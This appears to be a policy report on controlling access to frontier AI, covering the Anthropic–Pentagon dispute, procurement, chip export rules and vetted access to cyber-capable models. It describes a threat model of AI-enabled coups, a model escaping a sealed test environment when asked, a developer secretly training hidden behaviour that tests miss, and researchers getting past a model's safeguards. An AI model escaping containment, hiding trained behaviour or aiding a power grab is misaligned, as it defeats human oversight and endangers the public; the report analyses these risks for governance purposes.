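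The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. By August the government had largely dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. It still argued that Anthropic could secretly train a future version to follow the company's own moral views. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it, though tests might miss a well-hidden behaviour. That risk exists with every supplier, and the government's only objection specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

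Lin's ruling left the department free to choose its suppliers. It did not affect the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Anthropic challenged in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the history of that case. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, after weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military supplies during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology.

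Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it, and thought its history concerned hostile states (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). She thought a contractor openly enforcing its own terms was different. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

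The surviving designation affects companies other than Anthropic. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If the ruling stands, a supplier that publicly refuses a military use risks the same designation, and judges in Washington may do little to help it.

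### Purchasing as regulation

A government can also impose its demands through contracts. Executive Order 14409 describes the testing of frontier models as voluntary, but Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, argued in June that government purchasing could make it compulsory. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes three ways this could happen.

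Congress could require this directly, as it has long required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions, so private buyers got the accessible one as well.

The president could impose conditions on AI suppliers through agency rules. After Trump's order against "woke AI", the Department of Energy made compliance a condition of winning contracts and getting paid, and applied the clause to subcontractors at every level. In January 2026, Hegseth had similarly instructed that every contract for AI services must allow any lawful use.

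The least visible route is an individual purchase. Suppose two bids for an agency's AI help desk each score 80 points for quality and price. One wins because it gets 5 more points for using a model that went through the government's testing. After a few such contests, every serious bidder will volunteer for testing, and the agency can then make it a minimum requirement without excluding any bidder it wants. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, developed roughly this way. It began as guidance, became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and was later written into law by Congress.

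These terms can bind a developer that has never signed a government contract. A software company that runs veterans' medical appointments on a developer's API has to promise the government certain things about the model. It can keep those promises only if the developer accepts matching terms. A false statement to the government can bring heavy penalties, so the company has good reason to insist on those terms.

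On 5 June Trump turned the main lesson of the Anthropic dispute into policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. They can grant exceptions of up to a year. They must also change their purchasing rules so that they can quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers, which makes any one supplier's refusal matter less.

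The memorandum would have changed little technically for Anthropic, which already had no means of disabling the military's copies. Its effect on contracts is less clear. A supplier's right to end the agreement if the department crosses a stated line could count as an ability to prevent use, and suppliers would then have to give it up. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance by AI, but Anthropic was concerned about lawful surveillance.

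Tillipman's argument is partly a prediction, and companies do resist purchasing rules. By her account, industry pressure narrowed a set of cybersecurity rules for defence contractors and delayed them for years. She says contractors fight over the terms but rarely stop selling to the government. Purchasing rules also can't directly bind a developer that has no federal business and no customers with any. Few large developers are in that position, because so many other companies build products with their models.

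Officials have other tools for companies that resist. In October Michael became responsible for the government's relationship with AI developers on a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In an interview, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department, and said Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

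### Favouring or excluding political actors

A supplier could refuse to serve a party, campaign or newspaper it dislikes. In January 2024, OpenAI closed the account of a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a Democratic candidate for president, with money from a group supporting him. OpenAI told The Washington Post that its rules banned political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. Those rules applied to every candidate, so the case is weak evidence of favouritism, but it shows that a supplier can shut down a campaign tool a few days before a primary election.

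In the Anthropic dispute, the government excluded the supplier on political grounds. Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" when he ordered agencies to drop it, and Lin found that its public stance was a substantial reason for the punishment.

Known cases are a poor guide to how often suppliers favour one campaign over another, because a supplier doesn't have to publish its reasons for closing an account, and a campaign whose requests ran slowly would struggle to prove that this was deliberate. A single supplier still has little leverage over most campaigns, since drafting leaflets and sorting voters' emails don't require the best model and a prepared campaign could switch in a day or two. Timing matters more to campaigns than to most customers, though. A campaign that loses its software for four days a fortnight before the vote is without it for more than a quarter of the time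 left. A refusal of service would be much more serious if the major suppliers all joined in, as the card companies did against WikiLeaks.

### Keeping the strongest models

A developer can also use a model that it sells to nobody. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before the public knew it existed. When it announced the model in April 2026, it decided against a general release because the model could find flaws in software. Forrest (2026) writes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that the model found vulnerabilities in every operating system tested and escaped a sealed test environment when asked to try. Selected organisations got access, but the public had to wait until Fable 5 was released in June.

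Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, consider what might happen if a small group had sole use of much more powerful systems. The group could be a company's leaders, but it could also be military officers or a head of state. The argument needs four claims to hold:

1. People who seize power illegally need many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse.
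2. Advanced AI could do much of that work instead.
3. A few people could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's.
4. Nobody else would find out and stop them in time.

Seizing power can depend on soldiers' cooperation. In Moscow in August 1991, the leaders of a coup had the defence minister and the head of the KGB on their side, but elite troops refused to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. The expectation of such refusals may also deter generals from attempting a coup.

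It is much less certain whether AI could replace those people. Planning, hacking and propaganda are mostly done on computers, and current models already do a good deal of this work, but holding a city also takes physical force. Anthropic told the defence department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a coup would need machines at least as reliable as such weapons require. *AI-Enabled Coups* replies that its argument concerns future systems, and that armed forces are likely to hand more of their work to AI and robots. A military that needs fewer soldiers has fewer people who could disobey. NSPM-11 moves in that direction by directing American agencies to adopt AI faster, though it also requires that commanders remain responsible.

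Competition is the best reason to doubt that any one developer could have far better systems to itself. The leading closed developers had models of nearly equal quality in May 2026, and open-weight models were four to seven months behind on most measured tasks. But those comparisons cover only released models, so they leave out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at the time. Anthropic's private lead doesn't seem to have lasted long. By 26 June, less than three months after Mythos Preview was announced, OpenAI had GPT-5.6, which worried officials enough that they asked for a limited release. Forrest expects other developers to match Mythos soon.

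Davidson and colleagues reply that a small lead in time could become a large lead in capability if AI takes over improving AI. Suppose a company is four months ahead when its private model becomes good enough to make its research five times as fast. Its rivals reach the same point four months later. By then the company has made 20 months of progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability has grown fivefold. The rivals then speed up too, but they are still four months behind. The company's advantage could therefore be very large while it alone has such a model. That period would be short unless the company used it to hold its rivals back. A government could also remove the competition by merging the main developers into a single national project, which Davidson and colleagues regard as especially risky.

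Leaks make secrecy difficult. Fortune revealed the existence of Mythos at the end of March, before Anthropic had announced it. A memo that Amodei sent to staff on 27 February, attacking the defence department and OpenAI, had reached the press by 4 March. But employees can leak only what they see. They could know that a model exists without knowing what the chief executive uses it for, and a company that relies on AI for its research needs fewer people involved in the work. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they use them internally, and to train models to refuse to help with a coup.

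Government oversight protects the public from a company better than it protects them from the government. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in one evening, so the government could shut down an American company that plotted against the state, provided officials knew about the plot. If the plotters were in the White House, the same powers would help them. A supplier that then refused to let its model spy on citizens would be refusing as the troops in Moscow did, and NSPM-11 aims to prevent suppliers from doing this once the system is in use.

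The argument against leaving this check to companies is that nobody elected them, and an executive with the power to block a coup could also block a lawful policy he dislikes. That danger is smaller if the supplier publishes a few restrictions before it signs the contract, as Anthropic did with its two, than if it can decide case by case. Davidson and colleagues would rather give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. Anthropic's promise in June to give officials early access to new models does this only in part, because it covers the executive branch but not Congress, the courts or outside auditors, who would be the ones to resist a president.

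## Controlling access through chips and cloud computing

Every model needs chips to run, including open-weight models, which their developers cannot withdraw after release. A government that controls the supply of chips, or the companies that rent them out, can restrict users whom no developer could cut off. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to Chinese companies that rent such chips in other countries.

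### Why compute is easier to control than data or code

The best-known case for this approach is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues. They argued that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms, for four reasons:

- Governments can find it. Ten thousand AI chips need a large building with the power supply of a small town.
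- Governments can keep it from someone. Any number of people can hold the same file, but a chip can only be in one place.
- Governments can measure it. The number of chips multiplied by their speed gives the most computation a site can do.
- Few companies make it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them.

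These properties apply more to training than to inference. A frontier training run uses many thousands of connected chips for months. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has enough memory to run DeepSeek-V3 for a small company, and no government is likely to notice it. Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

### Cloud companies as checkpoints

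Many developers rent their chips, so *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies act as checkpoints between governments and developers. It gave them four roles:

- as securers, they protect models and data centres from theft and sabotage;
- as record keepers, they note who uses how much compute, and report it when the law requires;
- as verifiers, they check that customers are who they say they are and do what they claim;
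- as enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

Governments can require cloud companies to follow know-your-customer rules like those for banks. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024. It would require American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help hackers.

A cloud company can learn a lot without looking at a customer's data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days. Each chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second, so the company can work out from the bill that the customer could have done up to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is five times the EU's training threshold for systemic risk. But the bill would be the same if the customer had spent the 60 days running a chatbot. To tell whether the customer was training a model, the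 company could look at network traffic, since chips in a training run exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a worldwide licensing system for chips. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had to comply with most of it from 15 May.

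The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo were shut out. Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance, US regulators' measure of chip power. The law firm Perkins Coie equated this to about 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota by making certain commitments to the US government. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the aim was to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier.

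The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. An American developer would have needed permission to copy such weights to data centres in much of the world, even if it ran the model there itself.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. For the next year, companies disagreed about which older restrictions had survived. Quartz (2026) described the dispute over whether Chinese AI companies had obtained top Nvidia chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) stated in guidance of 31 May 2026 that chips going to companies with a Chinese parent had needed a licence all along, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. It also told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop operating.

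BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet is not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent one in another country. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), by an investor who writes about technology, cites a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies.

### The rule of November 2026

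BIS released a rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. That control was the only standing classification for models in the export regulations. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. American controls on inference now work mainly through hardware, although BIS can still restrict a particular model by letter.

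The main new restriction works in six steps:

1. It covers advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them, anywhere in the world, including American chips inside foreign-made machines.
2. It applies when a data centre provides computing power to or for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China.
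3. The amount must exceed 12,000,000 units of TPP, at one data centre or across linked ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole.
4. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers chips within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips will serve that purpose. Under American export law, being aware of a high probability counts as knowing.
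5. A later change of use also counts. An operator that bought chips for Japanese customers needs a licence before using them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.
6. Data centres that already provided such a service have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

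AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Strictly, the licence applies to moving or repurposing the chips, so BIS can act without waiting for Congress to settle whether it has power over remote access. Gear Live reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill to settle this question in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but that the Senate had not voted on it by the summer.

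### The threshold in chips

TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840. Perkins Coie's comparison of 790 million units to 50,000 chips gives nearly the same figure, 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which have a TPP of roughly 36,000.

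A data centre at the threshold, with 760 H100s, is far too small to train a frontier model. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would need almost 13 months to do 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But 760 H100s is a lot for inference. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that its whole service ran on an average of about 1,800 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A data centre at the threshold could have handled more than 40% of DeepSeek's traffic.

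*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aim of stopping companies from countries of concern using American chips to train advanced models. The threshold is low enough to restrict large inference services as well. BIS evidently knew this, because it exempted the commercial recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. These systems mostly do inference, running a trained model to predict what a user will click on.

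### Renting chips and buying answers

The rule treats companies differently according to how they get their inference. The data centres in the table below are in Japan unless stated otherwise.

| Situation | Does the 12,000,000 threshold catch it? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s at one site | Yes |
| It rents 500 at each of two linked sites | Yes, because the sites count together |
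| It rents 500 at each of two unconnected sites | No |
| A Chinese online shop rents 1,000 to recommend products | No, if the system qualifies for the exemption |
| A Japanese host runs a Chinese open-weight model for Japanese customers | No, because the computing is not for a Chinese company |
| A Chinese company buys answers from an American model through an API | Open to argument |

The last case matters most for control of inference. Morrison Foerster describes the condition as "significant compute" that a data centre provides "to or for" a Chinese company, and that wording could support either answer.

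A Chinese company that buys answers receives text and never controls a chip. BIS's earlier advice on remote use of software would also have exempted this purchase. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule narrows this position considerably but does not completely overturn it. But a data centre that answers a Chinese company's prompts is computing for that company in the ordinary sense of the word. The exemption for recommendation systems doesn't settle whether the rule covers such purchases, because it mainly helps companies that run their own models on rented chips.

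The narrower reading fits the stated aim better, but it would leave a large gap. An American developer could sell unlimited answers to a Chinese company that is not allowed to rent 1,000 chips without a licensed host. The company could train its own model on those answers, so a rule against training would still let it copy some of the results of training. To close the gap, the government would have to rely on developers' own policies or on another letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

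Under the broader reading, every large API seller would have to screen its customers. Suppose a seller runs 100,000 H100s at one site and Chinese companies account for 1% of its traffic. Their share is 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million units, which is above the threshold. The seller would have to find out who ultimately owns each customer and how much chip time each one uses, even though a chip may process many customers' requests at once. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could clarify the point when it revises the rule.

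Chinese developers that serve their own models from rented chips abroad are clearly covered. Other hosts can keep running the open weights those developers have already published, so current users lose nothing. Users could be harmed later if developers with less compute publish new models more slowly. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and if they fell further behind American models, American developers and the US government would gain leverage over buyers everywhere, including in allied countries.

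### Intermediaries

Chip controls work only if the people enforcing them know who the buyers are. Chips have often reached restricted buyers through companies in other countries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s.

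Nanos and colleagues rely partly on trade statistics. China records imports of Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan says it ships to China, partly because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. A server that goes through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Prices are better evidence, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. The statistics make large-scale diversion very likely, but they don't confirm the 1.5-gigawatt figure, which comes from private data that Nanos and colleagues' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to subscribers.

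The new rule makes data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories investigate their customers, including indirect owners. These checks help catch a subsidiary whose public records show a Chinese parent, but they are much less useful against a company whose local owners secretly act for someone else. American officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson puts its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. If the officials are right, Nvidia did not uncover the real buyer even though the purchases were very large.

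A company could also avoid the threshold by renting chips in small amounts. A Chinese company might rent 500 H100s from each of 20 unrelated hosts, 10,000 in total. It couldn't easily use them together for training, which needs fast connections between chips, but it could use them for inference because a small group of chips can answer each request. BIS might treat the sites as linked if the customer's software spreads requests among them. But the hosts might not know about each other, and the duty to get a licence depends on what a party knows. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train at home and run inference overseas, which this gap would make easier.

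### Foreign data centres

Cloud rules normally bind companies within one country, so a Malaysian host has no duty to obey an American know-your-customer law. The November rule affects the host because the host needs chips. Refusing to sell chips takes effect slowly, but the threat of refusal can make hosts disconnect tenants right away.

The rule seems to have had a quick effect. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that hosts with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put loans for such projects on hold. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Fear of future restrictions matters most to hosts that plan to grow. A host that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose, at least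 until those chips wear out or become outdated.

Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Export restrictions don't cover the chips in these data centres because the chips never leave the country. The US government could shut down such a site directly, though.

### Privacy

Because recommendation systems are exempt, a host must know whether a Chinese tenant is using its chips to recommend products or to run a chatbot before it can tell whether the tenant needs a licensed host. Billing records can't show that, and network traffic may not either, because both uses involve answering many small requests from outside. The host would have to rely on the customer's word or inspect the software.

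Some licences already require information about users. In January 2026, BIS began considering, case by case, sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200 (BIS, 2026). According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the buyer must describe how it checks customers' identities to prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant must also give BIS a list of intended remote users located in, or owned from, eight places including China, Russia and Iran. This collection of user information resembles Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

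Know-your-customer checks by cloud companies establish who a customer is, but not whether an approved customer is asking a model for help with a vaccine or a weapon. Finding that out requires reading prompts, which is far easier for a developer selling answers through its own API than for a host renting out chips. Rules requiring these checks are therefore better at excluding countries and named companies than at stopping dangerous uses.

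### Power for cloud companies and for one government

Licensing gives exempt companies an advantage. An American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under the new rule's reporting exemption, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would have a similar effect, moving chips to the largest American cloud companies without much reducing the total sold. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models, and as verifiers they would learn which competing developers were expanding and how fast. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that controls on compute could concentrate power, and wanted legal safeguards on how governments use them.

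The November rule went through few such safeguards. It took effect before the public could comment, and BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. It gives the US government a say over which tenants a data centre in Brazil or Singapore may serve, without either country's agreement. According to Stan, the rule also mentions import restrictions and new licence requirements as possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore's government responded mildly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) quotes its ministries as saying they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' export controls and were consulting the companies affected.

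### Domestic chips

How long this power lasts depends on how soon China can make enough of its own chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in March that the January rule could allow exports to China of up to a million chips, mostly H200s, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026 (IFP 2026). China's own production would therefore be equivalent to about 250,000 H200s, so losing access to foreign chips now would hurt Chinese developers a great deal.

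Before the November rule, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) argued that letting Chinese developers rent chips abroad served American interests better than stopping them. The United States could watch what they did and cut them off almost instantly, American companies earned the profits, and China had slightly less reason to use its own chips. The subscribers of its publisher include investors in the chip industry, which gains from more sales, but the point about revocable access is sound, because the United States can cut off access to a chip rented in Malaysia but can't take back one sold to a company in China. During 2026 the US government made it easier to sell H200s to China while making it harder for Chinese companies to rent any advanced chip elsewhere.

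The argument has two weaknesses. Washington can't directly disconnect a customer of a Malaysian company, so an instant cut-off depends on the host's cooperation. A Chinese developer can also train a model on rented chips and download the weights, which it keeps after losing access. Stopping the rental prevents that but gives China another reason to build chip factories. If Chinese factories doubled their output every year, they would be making the equivalent of a million H200s a year by 2028.

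## Restricting access for safety reasons

A developer that sells access to its models through its own API can refuse particular uses as well as particular customers. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved their models' strongest hacking abilities for customers they have vetted. Both companies also refuse some customers because of their country, and Anthropic refuses some because of who owns them. These limits can protect the public, weaken competitors, or do both.

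### Misuse, weak safeguards and copying

A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software so that engineers can fix it could find the same flaw for a criminal. Similarly, a model that helps design a vaccine might help someone make a virus more dangerous, and protecting a population is much harder than patching a computer program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records gains in both cybersecurity and biology for the earlier Mythos 5.1, which the company offered only to a small set of vetted organisations.

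The developer could sell the model to everyone and block dangerous requests, but when malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can mostly block legitimate work. If one in 10,000 security requests is malicious, a classifier that stops 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones will stop 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones out of every million. A developer that knows who its customers are can loosen the classifier for security professionals and leave it strict for everyone else.

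Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for the general release of a model like Mythos. A week later it released Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with strict classifiers added. An Anthropic product manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and would turn away some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Anthropic had accepted imprecise safeguards to release the model sooner.

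Copying poses a different kind of risk, because a competitor that trains a model on another model's answers may get many of its abilities without its safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic accused companies affiliated with Alibaba of doing this on a massive scale, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). But copying also costs the original developer money, so a developer would want to prevent it even if the copy were harmless.

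### Structured access

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over almost nine months, because it feared people would use the model to write disinformation. Once the full weights were public, OpenAI could no longer control them. The researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative in *Structured Access* (2022), in which the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an interface it controls. The developer can then allow safe uses, block dangerous ones and make the model harder to copy. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 already worked roughly this way.

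Remote inference suits this approach because every request passes through the seller's computers. The seller can keep records, look for patterns of misuse, and close accounts. It can also update its safeguards for all customers at once, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers got past those on Fable 5. But it can't see what a customer does with an answer, and an attacker may split a job among several accounts so that none looks suspicious.

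A seller can reduce the risk further by limiting what customers receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. A user who gets only a suggested patch can't ask for a way to exploit the flaw. The seller can then serve many more people, but whoever designs the product decides what those people can do with the model.

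### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another, in the video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had already patched both. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that will let outsiders check later that the company had the details in April.

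Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven named outside organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The named partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic promised the organisations up to $100 million in free use, an average of up to about $2 million each. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the list price of Fable 5.1.

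Axios reported that other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. In May the company began letting partners share their findings with regulators, other companies and the public, subject to the usual rules on disclosing flaws responsibly (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). Organisations without access could then get some of the benefit.

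The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic chose organisations whose software, if successfully attacked, could cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then the original partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools.

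From 21 August, large customers could use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, Anthropic's own product for scanning software. Anthropic said it was still working to build the model into partners' products. Security companies that competed with Claude Security therefore had to wait for a model that Anthropic was already selling, which gave Anthropic an advantage even if the delay had technical causes.

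On 6 October Anthropic opened the model to applicants generally, in three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these conditions:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's security | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
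| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models. Anthropic reviews all other applications for that tier together with the US government.

A security firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it can show that it was recently credited in the public catalogue of software flaws or that it holds a recognised accreditation. Otherwise, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of past work. These are reasonable signs of honesty, but requiring them makes it harder for new firms to compete with established ones. A firm also needs separate approval for each service it sells using this access, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model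 themselves.

### Daybreak

OpenAI announced Daybreak on 12 May, five weeks after Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* describes three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and a specialised version called GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI sold the general model to everyone and restricted access to the permissive versions, whereas Anthropic had at first restricted access to its whole model.

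OpenAI expanded Daybreak mainly through security companies. In June it let them use the model in services for their own customers, and more than 30 open-source projects had agreed to join a related effort to fix flaws, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. In August it added a more powerful specialised model and partners such as IBM and Cloudflare, Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partner keeps control of the model and does not pass access on to its customers. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks belong to both developers' programmes, so neither developer can easily threaten them with the loss of these tools.

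Under OpenAI's current rules, customers apply for one of two tiers, Daybreak Blue or the higher Daybreak Red, and no purchase or contract guarantees access. Individuals generally can't get Red. More capable models require a higher tier. Blue gives fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red, and GPT-6 Cyber requires Red and a further approval. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion vague enough to justify almost any decision.

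### Identity checks and stored prompts

Vetting customers works only if the seller knows who they are. An individual applicant to Anthropic's programme must present a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. These checks make it harder for someone Anthropic has banned to return under another name.

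Anthropic has also extended identity checks beyond security work. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that since 8 July the company has been able to ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans for identification. Techzine suggested that Anthropic might have wanted a way to put Fable 5 back on sale during the June export order.

Anthropic also requires members of its cyber programme to let it store their data, so that it can look for misuse. It exempts organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models, and plans to let others keep the records on cloud systems they control. OpenAI doesn't promise to delete data by default either. Stored prompts help suppliers catch a customer who plans an attack through a series of questions that each look innocent. A supplier could also learn from them which flaws a competing security company is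 looking for and how. How much Anthropic's plan would reduce that problem depends on who could read the records and when.

### Exclusion by country or owner

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its API. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reports that the block would start on 9 July and that Russia, Iran and North Korea were also missing from OpenAI's list of supported countries. OpenAI was enforcing an existing policy and gave no safety reason in the statement quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2024). Alibaba and the Chinese developer Zhipu immediately invited OpenAI's customers to switch to their models.

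In September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, such as China (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). If a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a start-up, the Beijing company's share of the start-up is only 36%. But it controls both companies, and the rule also covers ownership that gives control, so the rule would probably exclude the start-up. Unlike the American order of June 2026, the rule doesn't depend on the nationality of a company's employees.

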